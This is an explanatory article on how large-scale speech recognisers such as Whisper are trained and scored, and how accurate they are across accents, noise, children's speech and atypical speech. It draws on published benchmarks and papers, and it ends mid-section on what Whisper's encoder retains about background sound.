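# How well large-scale speech recognition handles accents, noise and atypical speech

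## How large-scale speech recognition is trained and scored

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded or live speech into text. It is used to caption videos, take dictation and draft notes from meetings and medical appointments. Older recognisers worked best on recordings similar to their training data, so a system trained on audiobooks did badly on telephone calls. Since 2022, many developers have instead trained one large neural network on hundreds of thousands of hours of audio from the web that already had some kind of transcript. The best-known result is Whisper, a family of models that OpenAI released in September 2022 with open weights, so anyone can download and run them.

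Whisper and its successors make few mistakes on an average recording, but more in noisy rooms, with some accents, and with speakers whose hearing loss, stutter or motor disorder affects their speech. OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3*, the model card for the largest current version, reports uneven accuracy across accents and dialects, and possibly across gender, race and age. The measured size of these gaps depends on the training data and on how researchers count errors.

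### From sound to text

Whisper is an encoder-decoder Transformer, a relative of the networks behind chatbots. The encoder processes the sound, and the decoder writes the text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), who introduced Whisper in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, chose an existing architecture so that any gain would come from the data rather than from a better network design.

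Whisper processes audio in fixed 30-second windows. It resamples the recording to 16,000 measurements a second, then computes a spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has at each frequency at each moment. Whisper's original spectrogram has 80 frequency bands spaced on the Mel scale, which, like human hearing, gives finer detail to low pitches than to high ones. Each column of the grid covers 25 milliseconds, and a new column starts every 10 milliseconds, so a 30-second window becomes 80 rows by 3,000 columns. Two small filtering layers then halve the number of columns, leaving one position for every 20 milliseconds.

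The encoder converts those 1,500 positions into 1,500 lists of numbers, but does not produce any words. In the largest models it has 32 layers. Each layer lets every position draw on all the others, so the numbers for a vowel can reflect the consonants around it and the speaker's voice.

The decoder writes the transcript one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the encoder's output and the text it has already written. Suppose a nurse says "please take two tablets at noon". From the sound alone, "noon" and "moon" might be similarly likely, but the preceding words make "noon" the better choice. Clear audio settles most choices, and the preceding text has more influence when the audio is muffled. Radford and colleagues call the decoder an audio-conditional language model, meaning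 a next-word predictor that takes a recording as well as text. Relying on language patterns helps with a bad phone line, but it can also produce fluent text that matches nothing anyone said, which researchers call hallucination.

Before the first word, the decoder outputs a few control tokens. One marks the start of the transcript, one identifies the language (there are 99), one selects transcription or translation into English, and an optional one switches off timestamps. A separate token marks windows with no speech. These tokens let one network do several jobs that earlier pipelines divided among separate programs, including identifying the language and detecting silence.

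To transcribe recordings longer than half a minute, Radford and colleagues slide the window along the recording, using the timestamps that the decoder predicts to decide where the next window starts. They also feed in the text of the previous window as context, so errors in one window can cause errors in the next. To reduce these errors, they added several rules. The decoder keeps five candidate transcripts instead of choosing only the most likely token each time. If its average confidence is too low, or if the text is so repetitive that a file-compression program can shrink it by more than a factor of 2.4, the software decodes the window again with some randomness. Together, the rules reduced the average error on seven collections of long recordings from 11.0% to 10.0%. The alternative is to cut the recording into slightly overlapping pieces, transcribe each separately and join the results.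 This is faster, but the sliding window is up to half a percentage point more accurate, according to OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3-turbo*, the model card for a smaller version of the model.

### Why use transcripts nobody checked?

A recogniser learns from pairs of audio and text, and good pairs are expensive to produce. A typical academic dataset of carefully transcribed speech contains about 1,000 hours. SpeechStew, a 2021 project that pooled seven existing datasets, reached 5,140 hours. Datasets of this size cover a small sample of the ways people talk and the places where they do it.

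Self-supervised pretraining avoids the cost of transcribing most of the training audio. A network such as wav2vec 2.0 learns the structure of speech from raw audio, and by 2021 researchers had scaled this method to a million hours. Radford and colleagues argue that it produces a very good encoder but no equally good decoder, so the network must be fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller transcribed dataset, before it can transcribe speech. They think fine-tuning reintroduces brittleness, because a network is very good at exploiting the quirks of whichever dataset it is trained on last. They cite an example from image recognition, in which fine-tuning a vision model on the ImageNet collection raised its accuracy there by 9.2% but produced no average gain on the same kinds of object in seven other collections.

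Weak supervision uses transcripts that nobody has checked line by line for training. The text, mainly web captions, was already published alongside the audio. Earlier projects had gathered 10,000 and 30,000 hours of audio this way before Whisper used 680,000. The approach assumes that the quantity and variety of the data outweigh the errors in the transcripts.

Radford and colleagues tested the effect of more training data by training the same medium-sized model on samples of their data. Its average error rate on English was 30.5% with 3,405 hours, 14.4% with 13,621 hours, 10.9% with 54,486 hours and 9.9% with the full 681,070 hours. The last twelvefold increase in data therefore lowered the error rate by one percentage point in English, and by about seven points in other languages, from 36.4% to 29.2%. The experiment could not show whether the gains shrank because the models were too small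 and too briefly trained for so much data, or because adding data was close to having no further benefit.

It is uncertain how much of Whisper's strength on unfamiliar recordings comes from the variety in its training audio. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey of the field, plausibly credits the scale and diversity of the data for the model's tolerance of noise and accents. But Radford and colleagues suspected that the strong decoder also contributed, and they had not trained the encoder and decoder separately to check.

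### How OpenAI built the dataset

The team started with audio from the internet that already had transcripts. Much of the text was poor, and a good deal of it came from other speech recognisers. Training on machine-generated transcripts would teach the model to imitate those recognisers, so the team wrote rules to detect them. Older recognisers often leave out punctuation and capitals, so the team removed transcripts that were entirely in lower case or had no commas, as these were probably machine-generated.

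Next, one program guessed the language of the audio and another the language of the text. If the two disagreed, the team discarded the pair, unless the text was English, in which case it kept the pair as an example of translation into English. This rule caused at least one large error. Most of the 9,000 hours classed as Welsh speech with English translations was English speech with English captions, which the audio program had labelled as Welsh. The 9,000 hours exceeded the dataset's totals for French, Spanish or Russian.

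The team then removed near-duplicate transcripts, cut the audio into 30-second segments and paired each segment with the words spoken in it. It kept a fraction of the silent segments so that the model would learn to recognise silence. After training a first model, the team checked the model's error rate on each data source and inspected by hand the sources that were both large and error-prone. Many had partial or misaligned transcripts, and the team removed the low-quality sources. It also deleted training transcripts that overlapped with test sets it thought were at risk of overlap, chiefly a set of TED talks.

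Cleaning the training data did not remove every problem. Early Whisper models tended to insert speakers' names, usually the wrong ones, because many web captions begin with the speaker's name, which can rarely be inferred from a 30-second window of audio. Brief fine-tuning on transcripts without speaker labels stopped this.

Most of the remaining audio was in English. Mintlify's *Model card*, a copy of OpenAI's documentation, gives 438,000 hours of English speech with English text (65%), 126,000 hours of other languages with English text (18%) and 117,000 hours of other languages with text in the same language (17%). The last group covers 98 languages, or 96 by the original paper's count, and most of them have less than 1,000 hours each. Radford and colleagues fitted a line to the results across languages on Fleurs, a multilingual test, and estimated that the error rate halves for every sixteenfold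 increase in a language's training hours.

Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same calculation for groups of speakers. The paper breaks the data down by language but not by accent, age or disability. The European Open Source AI Index, a catalogue of what AI developers disclose, lists the specific data sources as not fully documented and the training code as not public. If the web has few captioned videos of people with slurred or halting speech, Whisper's training data probably has few as well. This is an inference from how OpenAI collected the data, and it can't be checked with the information published so far.

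### Counting the errors

The standard score is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the transcript with a reference, usually a careful human transcription, and counts the smallest number of edits that would turn one into the other:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words (spoken but missing from the transcript), I the number of inserted words (in the transcript but never spoken) and N the number of words in the reference. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses the same formula in its *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*, which explains how it ranks commercial systems.

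Take the nurse again.

- Spoken: "please take two tablets at noon"
- Transcript: "please take tablets at new moon"

The transcript is missing "two" (a deletion), has an extra "new" (an insertion), and has "moon" where the nurse said "noon" (a substitution). Three errors in six spoken words give 3/6, or 50%. The words have to be aligned before the errors are counted. Comparing the two six-word sentences position by position would give four errors, because the missing "two" shifts the words after it.

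Insertions have no upper limit, so the word error rate can exceed 100%. Whisper's large-v2 model scored 156.5% on Sindhi speech in Fleurs, which means it made more errors than there were words in the reference transcripts. The formula also gives every word the same weight, even a word like "two" in a dosage instruction.

Evaluators have to decide which differences count as errors before they apply the formula. If the reference transcript reads "Um, please take two tablets at noon." and the recogniser returns "please take 2 tablets at noon", a strict comparison finds "Um," missing, "two" replaced by "2" and "noon." replaced by "noon". Those three errors in seven words give an error rate of 43%, for a transcript most people would call perfect. Text normalisation rewrites both versions into a common form before they are compared. Whisper's English normaliser strips punctuation and anything in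 brackets, deletes "um", "uh" and similar sounds, expands contractions such as "you're", writes numbers as digits and converts British spellings to American. This makes the two sentences identical, so the error rate falls to zero. The nurse's garbled sentence would still score 50%, because none of its errors is a matter of style.

On several test collections, normalisation cut Whisper's word error rate by up to half, usually because of an oddity in the reference transcripts, such as a space in the middle of every contraction. Radford and colleagues developed the normalisation rules while looking at Whisper's own output, so the rules might favour Whisper. They checked this by scoring the same transcripts with an independent normaliser. The two agreed on most collections, but on two collections of telephone conversations and one of read newspaper text, OpenAI's normaliser helped Whisper noticeably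 more than it helped rival models.

Normalisation outside English was much cruder. OpenAI had no linguists to write rules for every language, so it only lowercased the text and removed punctuation and bracketed phrases. For languages written without spaces between words, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai, it scored characters instead of words, so a 10% error rate in Thai is not comparable with a 10% error rate in English. Other developers are now working on better normalisation. Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, a December 2026 technical post from the French AI company, announces an open-source normaliser as part of a test method for more than 50 languages.

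These scoring rules reflect a judgement about what a correct transcript is. The scorer deletes "um" from both the reference transcript and the system's output, so keeping or dropping hesitations doesn't affect the score, though it matters to some users. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) describes one setting that keeps filler words and false starts for compliance work, and another that removes fillers for captions.

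### The systems in use in late 2026

OpenAI has revised Whisper several times. The first models ranged from "tiny", with 39 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to "large", with 1.55 billion. Large-v2 had 2.5 times as many passes over the training data. Large-v3 uses a finer spectrogram, with 128 bands, and was trained on 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio plus 4 million hours that large-v2 had transcribed. OpenAI reports that these changes reduced errors by 10% to 20% compared with large-v2. OpenAI had removed machine-made transcripts from the training data for the first models, but large-v3 learned mostly from them, so any voice that large-v2 habitually mistranscribed would have entered the new training data with the wrong words. The turbo version keeps large-v3's encoder but cuts the decoder from 32 layers to 4, which makes it much faster and slightly less accurate.

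Whisper cannot transcribe live speech without extra engineering, a limitation that OpenAI's newer models partly address. *Introducing our next generation audio models* presented gpt-4o-transcribe, which beat Whisper on several tests, and credited the gain to reinforcement learning and further training on varied, high-quality audio. *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) added models that work while a person is still talking. The latest pair, presented in *GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe*, has one model for live speech and one for finished recordings. Users can supply background about the recording and a list of likely names.

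*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 systems from 26 organisations as of 27 March 2026, including 18 from Nvidia and 14 from Meta. Nearly a third of the open models reused Whisper's encoder or architecture. The most accurate on short English clips instead used a Conformer encoder, which mixes Transformer layers with local filters, and a Transformer decoder or a complete language model. Systems with lighter decoders were faster but somewhat less accurate. Nvidia's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 processed audio 3,390 times faster than real time, against 146 times for Whisper large-v3. Meta's Omnilingual ASR covers 1,676 languages but had a higher English error rate than Whisper, 8.14% against 7.44%.

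Some general-purpose language models now take audio directly, and a few transcribe very well without training aimed specifically at transcription. One is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which The Decoder's early 2026 news report *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* placed second in that ranking, with an error rate of 2.9%. Google has since released a dedicated transcription model, which *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* (Melendo Casado and Leonhard, 2026) announced in August. General ability with audio does not guarantee accurate transcription, though. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Flash had an error rate of 13.5% in late November.

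That last figure is from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, the most current public ranking. At the end of November 2026, Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview led it with 1.7%, followed by ElevenLabs' Scribe v3 at 1.9% and models from Microsoft and China Telecom at 2.0%. Mistral's best model scored 2.1%, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe 2.6%, GPT Transcribe 3.3% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe 3.4%. Whisper large-v3 scored between 4.1% and 4.5% on two of the services that host it and 10.1% on a third. The weights should be the same on all three, so the difference probably comes from the surrounding software that cuts up the audio and handles failed windows.

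Several models appear in both rankings, and the two do not agree on the order.

| Model | Srivastav and colleagues, March 2026 | Artificial Analysis, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe (March 2026) | 5.42% | 4.6% |
| Nvidia Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63% | 4.3% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83% | 2.2% |
| Nvidia Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 6.05% | 6.4% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro | 6.21% | 3.1% |
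| OpenAI Whisper large-v3 | 7.44% | 4.1–4.5% on two hosts |

Cohere's model led the first list, two points ahead of Whisper, but was slightly behind Whisper in the second. (Cohere has since released Transcribe 2, which it describes as the most accurate open-weight model for English.) The most likely reason for the difference is the test audio. Srivastav and colleagues average over clips of under 30 seconds from audiobooks, meetings, talks, podcasts, financial calls and the European Parliament. Artificial Analysis gives half the weight to its own recordings of the kind of speech people use with voice assistants, and the rest to parliamentary speeches and company earnings calls whose reference transcripts it has cleaned up.

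A single model's error rate varies considerably with the recordings used to test it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in February that Scribe v2 made errors on 1.6% of words in the voice-assistant recordings and 4.1% in the earnings calls. Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 has an error rate of 2.0% on the Artificial Analysis index and, by Microsoft's own measurement, an average of 5.2% over 60 languages of Fleurs. Neither ranking includes a collection devoted to deaf speakers, people who stutter or people with impaired speech.

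## What robustness means for a speech recogniser

Recordings from daily use differ from the ones in either ranking. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on. A recogniser is robust if its error rate stays low under such a shift, so calling a system robust means little without specifying the shift.

For speech it helps to separate shifts in the recording, the speaker and the content. The nurse who says "please take two tablets at noon" might say it over a bad phone line, might speak with a strong Vietnamese accent, or might name a drug that hardly appears in any web caption. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, built a benchmark along these lines in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and ran seven recognisers on it. They used only recordings of real people and added distortions such as echo by computer. Simulating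 a distant microphone raised the systems' average error rate on read English sentences from 4.1% to 15.8%. Four of the systems had these error rates on English speech with a shift in speaker (the first three columns) or in content (the last two):

| System | Speakers over 50 | Non-native accents | Children | Under six words | Cut off mid-sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 0.2% | 4.1% | 21.7% | 39.8% | 12.2% |
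| GPT-4o Transcribe | 1.1% | 2.6% | 29.4% | 38.7% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.7% | 3.0% | 18.2% | 73.9% | 10.6% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v1 | 0.8% | 2.2% | 29.3% | 57.2% | 12.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error rate of the seven systems on children's speech and the highest on very short utterances. Robustness in one language also does not carry over to another. Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio had the highest error rate of the seven on accented English, at 6.8%, but the lowest by 30 percentage points on regional varieties of Mandarin, at 7.5%. Whisper had an error rate of 51.0% on the same Mandarin recordings.

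Some of these figures need careful interpretation. One wrong word in a two-word reply is a 50% error rate, so even a decent system would score badly in the column for short utterances. Whisper's 0.2% error rate on speakers over 50 is lower than its rate on clean audiobooks, which suggests that this sample was easy. Some of the English groups have only 300 clips, and several of the systems have successors. Still, the recordings were not hard for people to transcribe, since independent annotators had an average error rate of 4.7%.

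### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

A more accurate system usually does better under a shift too, so it is hard to tell whether a training method has improved robustness or only accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) developed a way to separate the two in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Suppose classifier A labels 80% of images correctly on a standard test and 75% on a shifted one, and classifier B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both tests, but it loses 14 points under the shift, while A loses 5.

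Their measure, effective robustness, is the accuracy under shift beyond what accuracy on the standard test would predict:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

A model f's effective robustness is acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)), where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model that scores x on the standard test. β comes from a line fitted to the accuracies of 78 ordinary models after a logit transformation, ln(x/(1−x)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If the line predicts 67% for model A, which scores 75% on the shifted test, and 78% for model B, which scores 76%, then A's effective robustness is +8 points and B's is −2.

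A technique could raise ρ while making a model worse on both tests. Relative robustness, the change in a model's accuracy on the shifted test when the technique is applied, would reveal this. A useful technique should improve both ρ and relative robustness.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers and found that only training on larger and more varied data helped against several natural shifts, and it helped only a little. On a new replica of the standard test, the best such model cut the loss of accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another model, trained on 300 times as many images as usual, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, meaning it did slightly worse under shift than its accuracy on the standard test predicted. Robustness to artificial distortions such as blur correlated only weakly (0.24) with robustness on new photographs. Tay and colleagues found something similar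 in speech, where Whisper had an error rate of 3.7% on computer-generated children's voices and 21.7% on real children reading the same words. Taori and colleagues did not test shifts between demographic groups, and said that neglecting them could harm people whom the data underrepresents.

### How the Whisper paper used the idea

Radford and colleagues used LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, as their standard test because so many recognisers had been trained on it. Machines had supposedly reached human level on it in 2015, with an error rate of 5.3% against 5.8% for people, and the best machine error rate later fell to 1.4%. Yet on other recordings, recognisers trained on LibriSpeech made about twice as many errors as a person. Radford and colleagues explain that the machines had been trained on audiobooks from the same collection and the people had not, so the test measured a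 different ability in each. They therefore tested Whisper zero-shot, meaning without training it on any of the test collections' own training data.

They then compared Whisper large-v2 with a version of wav2vec 2.0, the LibriSpeech-trained model closest to it on the audiobook test. Both had an error rate of 2.7% on that test, so any difference on other tests would count as effective robustness.

| Test collection | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper large-v2 |
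|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean audiobooks (the reference) | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| LibriSpeech, harder audiobooks | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| WSJ, read newspaper text | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| TED-LIUM, TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Fleurs, read sentences | 14.6% | 4.4% |
| VoxPopuli, European Parliament | 17.9% | 7.3% |
| Artie, read sentences | 24.5% | 6.2% |
| Switchboard, telephone calls | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| Common Voice, volunteers reading aloud | 29.9% | 9.0% |
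| CallHome, telephone calls | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| CORAAL, interviews in African American English | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| AMI, meetings, headset microphones | 37.0% | 16.9% |
| CHiME-6, dinner parties | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| AMI, meetings, one distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% |

Excluding the reference collection, the average error rate is 29.3% for wav2vec 2.0 and 12.8% for Whisper. Whisper made an average of 55.2% fewer errors per collection, ranging from 75% fewer on Artie to 16% fewer on the harder audiobooks, which are the closest to wav2vec 2.0's training data. Even the smallest Whisper model, which had a much higher error rate on LibriSpeech (6.7%), roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained models on the other collections.

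Radford and colleagues also compared Whisper with professional transcribers on 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings. The human transcription services were a fraction of a percentage point better, and a service combining people with software was 1.15 points better.

A serious objection to the matched comparison also comes from image recognition. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the result depends on which models' training data the reference test resembles. Models trained on captioned web photographs looked more robust than models trained on ImageNet when measured against ImageNet, the usual reference, but less robust when measured against a test set drawn from the web photographs. When Shi and colleagues predicted accuracy on the shifted data from both reference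 tests together, the average advantage of one family of web-trained models fell from 6.0 points to zero, and that of another fell from 2.6 points to 0.8.

LibriSpeech was part of wav2vec 2.0's training data but not Whisper's, so a 2.7% error rate on it suggests broader skill in Whisper's case. Comparing the two models at that matched score therefore probably exaggerates Whisper's effective robustness. Correcting for this would require a test set drawn from Whisper's own training data, which OpenAI has not released. Whisper is still the better choice for transcribing phone calls, with an error rate of 13.8% against 28.3% for wav2vec 2.0. But it may do better only because it was trained on audio closer to these test sets, rather than because it handles unfamiliar audio better in general.

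### What more data buys

In the Whisper team's experiment on training-set size, each increase in data improved English recognition by less than the one before. Doubling the smallest sample cut the English error rate by 10.9 percentage points, and the next three doublings cut it by 5.2, 2.1 and 1.4 points. The final increase, which was twelvefold, cut it by only one point. Other languages started from an error rate of 92.4% and gained 56 points over the first four doublings. Radford and colleagues suggested that English recognition was approaching human level, which would leave little to gain.

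An open replication, *OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. The team collected 3 million hours of English audio from the web and trained models with Whisper's architecture on 1 million of them. Their medium-sized model had an average error rate of 12.8% on 14 collections of short clips, against 12.4% for its Whisper equivalent. Increasing a small model's training data from 50,000 to 1 million hours lowered its error rate by 2.1 percentage points on short clips and 0.6 on long recordings. The model may have been too small to make full use of the extra data.

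Filtering the training data lowered the error rate about eight times as much as using twenty times as much data, though the filtering was tested on a slightly smaller model. The smallest model had an error rate of 37.2% when trained on 2 million unfiltered hours of audio, and 20.7% when a filter removed 55% of those hours.

### The argument from scale

Many people in the field expect scale to make speech recognisers robust. They reason that web audio is varied, that a model trained on varied audio learns features that carry over to new recordings, and that more web audio will therefore reduce errors for everyone. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* concludes that scale and diversity can replace careful curation. Each step of this reasoning holds to some extent.

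#### Who is missing from captioned web audio?

Web audio varies in microphones, rooms and topics. Variety in speakers is less certain, because Whisper-style training needs audio that somebody has captioned. Captioning takes money or effort, so broadcasters, universities and companies probably supply a disproportionate amount of the captioned audio. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that Whisper's training audio came mainly from English-centric parts of the internet.

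The filters may narrow the range further. The one that helped Ngo and colleagues so much compares each uploaded transcript with a machine transcript of the same audio, and discards the audio and its uploaded transcript if the two transcripts differ too much (an error rate above 50% for a whole document, or 70% for a segment). If a man with slurred speech posts a video with careful captions and the machine gets 60% of his words wrong, the filter discards the video as badly captioned. The next recogniser then has less speech to train on from the people the current one transcribes worst. OpenAI took a smaller risk of this kind when it used an early model's error rates to pick out suspect sources, but staff then inspected the sources by hand.

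The size of this effect is unknown. Ngo and colleagues judged the filter by average error over 14 test collections, and that average would hardly change if the filter removed a few thousand unusual speakers. Outsiders could investigate, since the team published identifiers for the recordings it collected and for those it kept.

#### Do the test sets resemble the training data?

The best evidence that models learn something transferable from varied audio comes from another experiment by Ngo and colleagues. They trained the same model on either web audio or a mixture of academic collections. The web-trained model did better on dinner-party recordings and on African American English, neither of which was in the academic mixture. Because both versions processed the same total amount of audio, the kind of data must have made the difference.

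It is less clear how far such transfer extends. Radford and colleagues removed overlapping transcripts for only one test collection, the TED talks, so they can't rule out that Whisper's training data included some of the other test material. A subtler problem, which Shi and colleagues raise about image models, is that a test set may no longer count as a shift once the training data covers much of the web. Whisper's lowest error rates are on talks and read text, which people often publish with captions. Its highest are on recordings of dinner parties and recordings from distant microphones. Distant speech is also harder for people, so this pattern alone doesn't show that transfer has a limit. The recordings of children in Tay and colleagues' benchmark are better evidence of one, because people could understand them but every system had an error rate of at least 18%.

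#### What can an average over datasets say about groups?

A recogniser's overall error rate is a poor measure of robustness, because a large rise in errors for a small group of speakers barely changes it. If a group speaks 2% of the words in a test set and its error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the overall rate rises by 0.2 percentage points, and a slight improvement for everyone else would hide that rise.

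In Ngo and colleagues' tests on short clips, Whisper large-v3 had a lower average error rate than large-v2 (11.7%, down from 12.1%) and did better on clean audiobooks (2.0%, down from 2.7%). But its error rate was higher on interviews in African American English (18.7%, up from 16.2%) and on recordings from the European Parliament (9.5%, up from 7.3%). The two models were almost level (19.6% and 19.4%) on full-length versions of the interviews, with Whisper's rules for re-decoding doubtful passages switched on, so some of the loss depends on the surrounding software. Chance may also play a part, because each Whisper version is the product of one training run, and *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found that the gap between groups of speakers changes when researchers train the same system again.

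Developers would catch such losses if they tested for them. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) reviewed the technical reports for 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025. They counted 61 evaluations on English test sets, of which only 12 considered accent.

### Could scale still be enough?

People who expect scale to be enough can answer most of these objections. Errors have fallen steeply for groups that earlier systems served badly, even where gaps remain. On interviews in African American English, Whisper's error rate was less than half that of a model trained on LibriSpeech. Bigger models can also narrow the gaps. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) compared two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR. The ratio between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served groups was smaller in the larger model,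 both for accent (1.8, down from 2.7) and for ethnicity (3.0, down from 3.7). The larger model also had the lowest error rate for Black speakers of the nine systems they tested, 8.5%, although its rate for white speakers was only 2.8%. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* gives some support too, since the gaps became more stable when the adaptation data was larger and more varied, though not for every kind of group.

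Metzger and colleagues found that the gap between standard and minority accents had shrunk significantly over four years on only two of eight test collections. This is weaker evidence about the effect of scale than it appears, because they ordered systems by release date rather than scale. The largest setback they report, 65 points on one accent, came with Meta's MMS, which was designed to cover more than 1,000 languages, so it is little evidence of what more English data would do. Nvidia's Canary-Qwen is stronger evidence against the view that scale will close the gap, because it was built for accuracy and ranks near the top of the Open ASR Leaderboard. Its error rates on two accents were 6.7 and 10.1 points higher than those of earlier Whisper models.

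Ginjala and colleagues found that, from Whisper small to Whisper large-v3, the ratio for ethnicity fell from 4.0 to 3.1 while the ratio for accent rose from 3.2 to 5.3. The two models differ in training data as well as size, so scale alone does not explain either change. Gaps also remain in the latest commercial voice systems. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 correctly answered 93.8% of questions spoken in a General American voice and 88.1% of those spoken in a Mandarin-accented one, though this test measured comprehension, not transcription.

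Much of the disagreement is about whether "more data" means more of the same mixture or more of what is missing from it. Across languages, sixteen times the training hours halve the error rate. If this pattern also held for a group of speakers who contribute 680 of Whisper's 680,000 hours, halving their error rate by scaling up the whole mixture would take a total of about 11 million hours of audio. Collecting only their speech would take about 10,200 extra hours, an increase of 1.5%. Radford and colleagues recommend such targeted collection for rare languages, but their paper did not test whether the pattern holds for accents or impaired speech.

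## Background noise, echo and distance

Acoustic shifts are easier to study than most, because a researcher can take a clean recording and damage it by a known amount. The usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech relative to the power of the background sound, in decibels:

SNR = 10 log₁₀ (P_speech / P_noise)

The scale is logarithmic, so every 10 dB is a factor of ten. Ordinary conversation reaches a listener one metre away at about 60 decibels, which gives these rough equivalents:

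| SNR | Speech power relative to noise | Roughly like hearing someone a metre away in |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 100 times | a quiet office |
| 10 dB | 10 times | an office where several people are talking |
| 0 dB | equal | a busy café |
| −5 dB | about a third | a car at motorway speed |

People raise their voices when it is loud, so real ratios tend to be a little better than the table suggests.

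Distance also lowers the signal-to-noise ratio. In the open air, speech loses about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. If a phone records the nurse at a ratio of 20 dB from 25 centimetres away, it will record the same words at about 2 dB from two metres, assuming the background noise doesn't change. Indoors, the walls reflect some of the lost sound back, but it arrives late, as echo.

### Kinds of interference

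One recording can be much harder to transcribe than another with the same SNR. Noise from a fan or an engine keeps nearly the same mix of frequencies from one second to the next, so a network can learn to discount it. Engine and tyre noise is also concentrated at low frequencies, below most of the sounds that distinguish one consonant from another, so car noise at −5 dB SNR does less harm than chatter at the same SNR.

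Echo, or reverberation, is different because the interfering sound is the speech itself. If s is the clean speech, h the room's response to a single click and n the noise, the microphone picks up

y(t) = (s ∗ h)(t) + n(t)

where ∗ is convolution, which here means that delayed and weaker copies follow every sound. The end of "two" smears into the start of "tablets". A room can do this with no background noise at all, so SNR as defined above does not capture it.

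Telephones remove part of the speech signal. A traditional line carries roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, and much of the energy that separates "s" from "f" lies above that range. Codecs, the programs that compress audio for transmission, discard further detail, and a bad connection drops whole fragments.

Competing voices are usually the hardest case. Another person's speech occupies the same frequencies as the target's and has the same rhythm of syllables and pauses. Recognisers also learn to transcribe any speech, and a recording from one microphone may contain nothing to show which voice the user wants. A crowd is easier in this respect than one clear voice nearby, because many voices blur into something closer to steady noise.

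Recording with a distant microphone combines most of these problems. On the AMI meetings, Whisper's error rate was more than twice as high with a distant microphone as with headsets, although the speakers and the words were the same.

### Whisper in a simulated pub

Radford and colleagues added noise to LibriSpeech's clean audiobooks and tracked the error rate as the noise grew. They used white noise (a steady hiss) and pub noise (the ambient sound and chatter of a crowded bar), and set the noise level relative to the speech power of each recording. They compared Whisper with 14 other models. Twelve of these had been pre-trained or fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, and the other two, from Nvidia, had been trained on a mixture of data that included it.

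At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, where the speech has 10,000 times the power of the noise, many of the 14 models made fewer errors than Whisper, and the Nvidia models made the fewest. When pub noise brought the ratio below 10 dB, all 14 made more errors than Whisper. The second-best model at 40 dB, which its developers had fine-tuned on LibriSpeech alone, lost accuracy even faster than the Nvidia models as the noise increased.

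This is stronger evidence for Whisper than the previous section's matched comparison of effective robustness, because Whisper made fewer errors in heavy noise even though the test used the kind of audio the competing models had trained on. But mixing speech with pub noise only partly reproduces the conditions of a real pub. The readers spoke calmly into a good microphone instead of raising their voices, there was no echo, and the background chatter contained no intelligible voice.

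*Distil-Whisper* (2023), which introduced a smaller model trained to imitate Whisper, repeated the test. The smaller model combines a frozen copy of Whisper's encoder with a shorter decoder. Its error rate rose less steeply than those of LibriSpeech-trained models and came close to Whisper's once the signal-to-noise ratio in pub noise fell below 10 dB. This suggests that much of Whisper's tolerance for noise comes from the encoder, but the evidence is not conclusive because the new decoder was trained on Whisper's transcripts.

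### What the encoder keeps

Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023) found in *Whisper-AT* that Whisper's encoder retains information about background sound. Many engineers have assumed that a robust recogniser should not do this, and have designed training methods to make it represent speech the same way whatever the background. The researchers froze the network, played it short clips of 50 kinds of environmental sound, and trained a very simple classifier to identify the sounds from each layer's output. The classifier would have failed if Whisper had discarded background sound.

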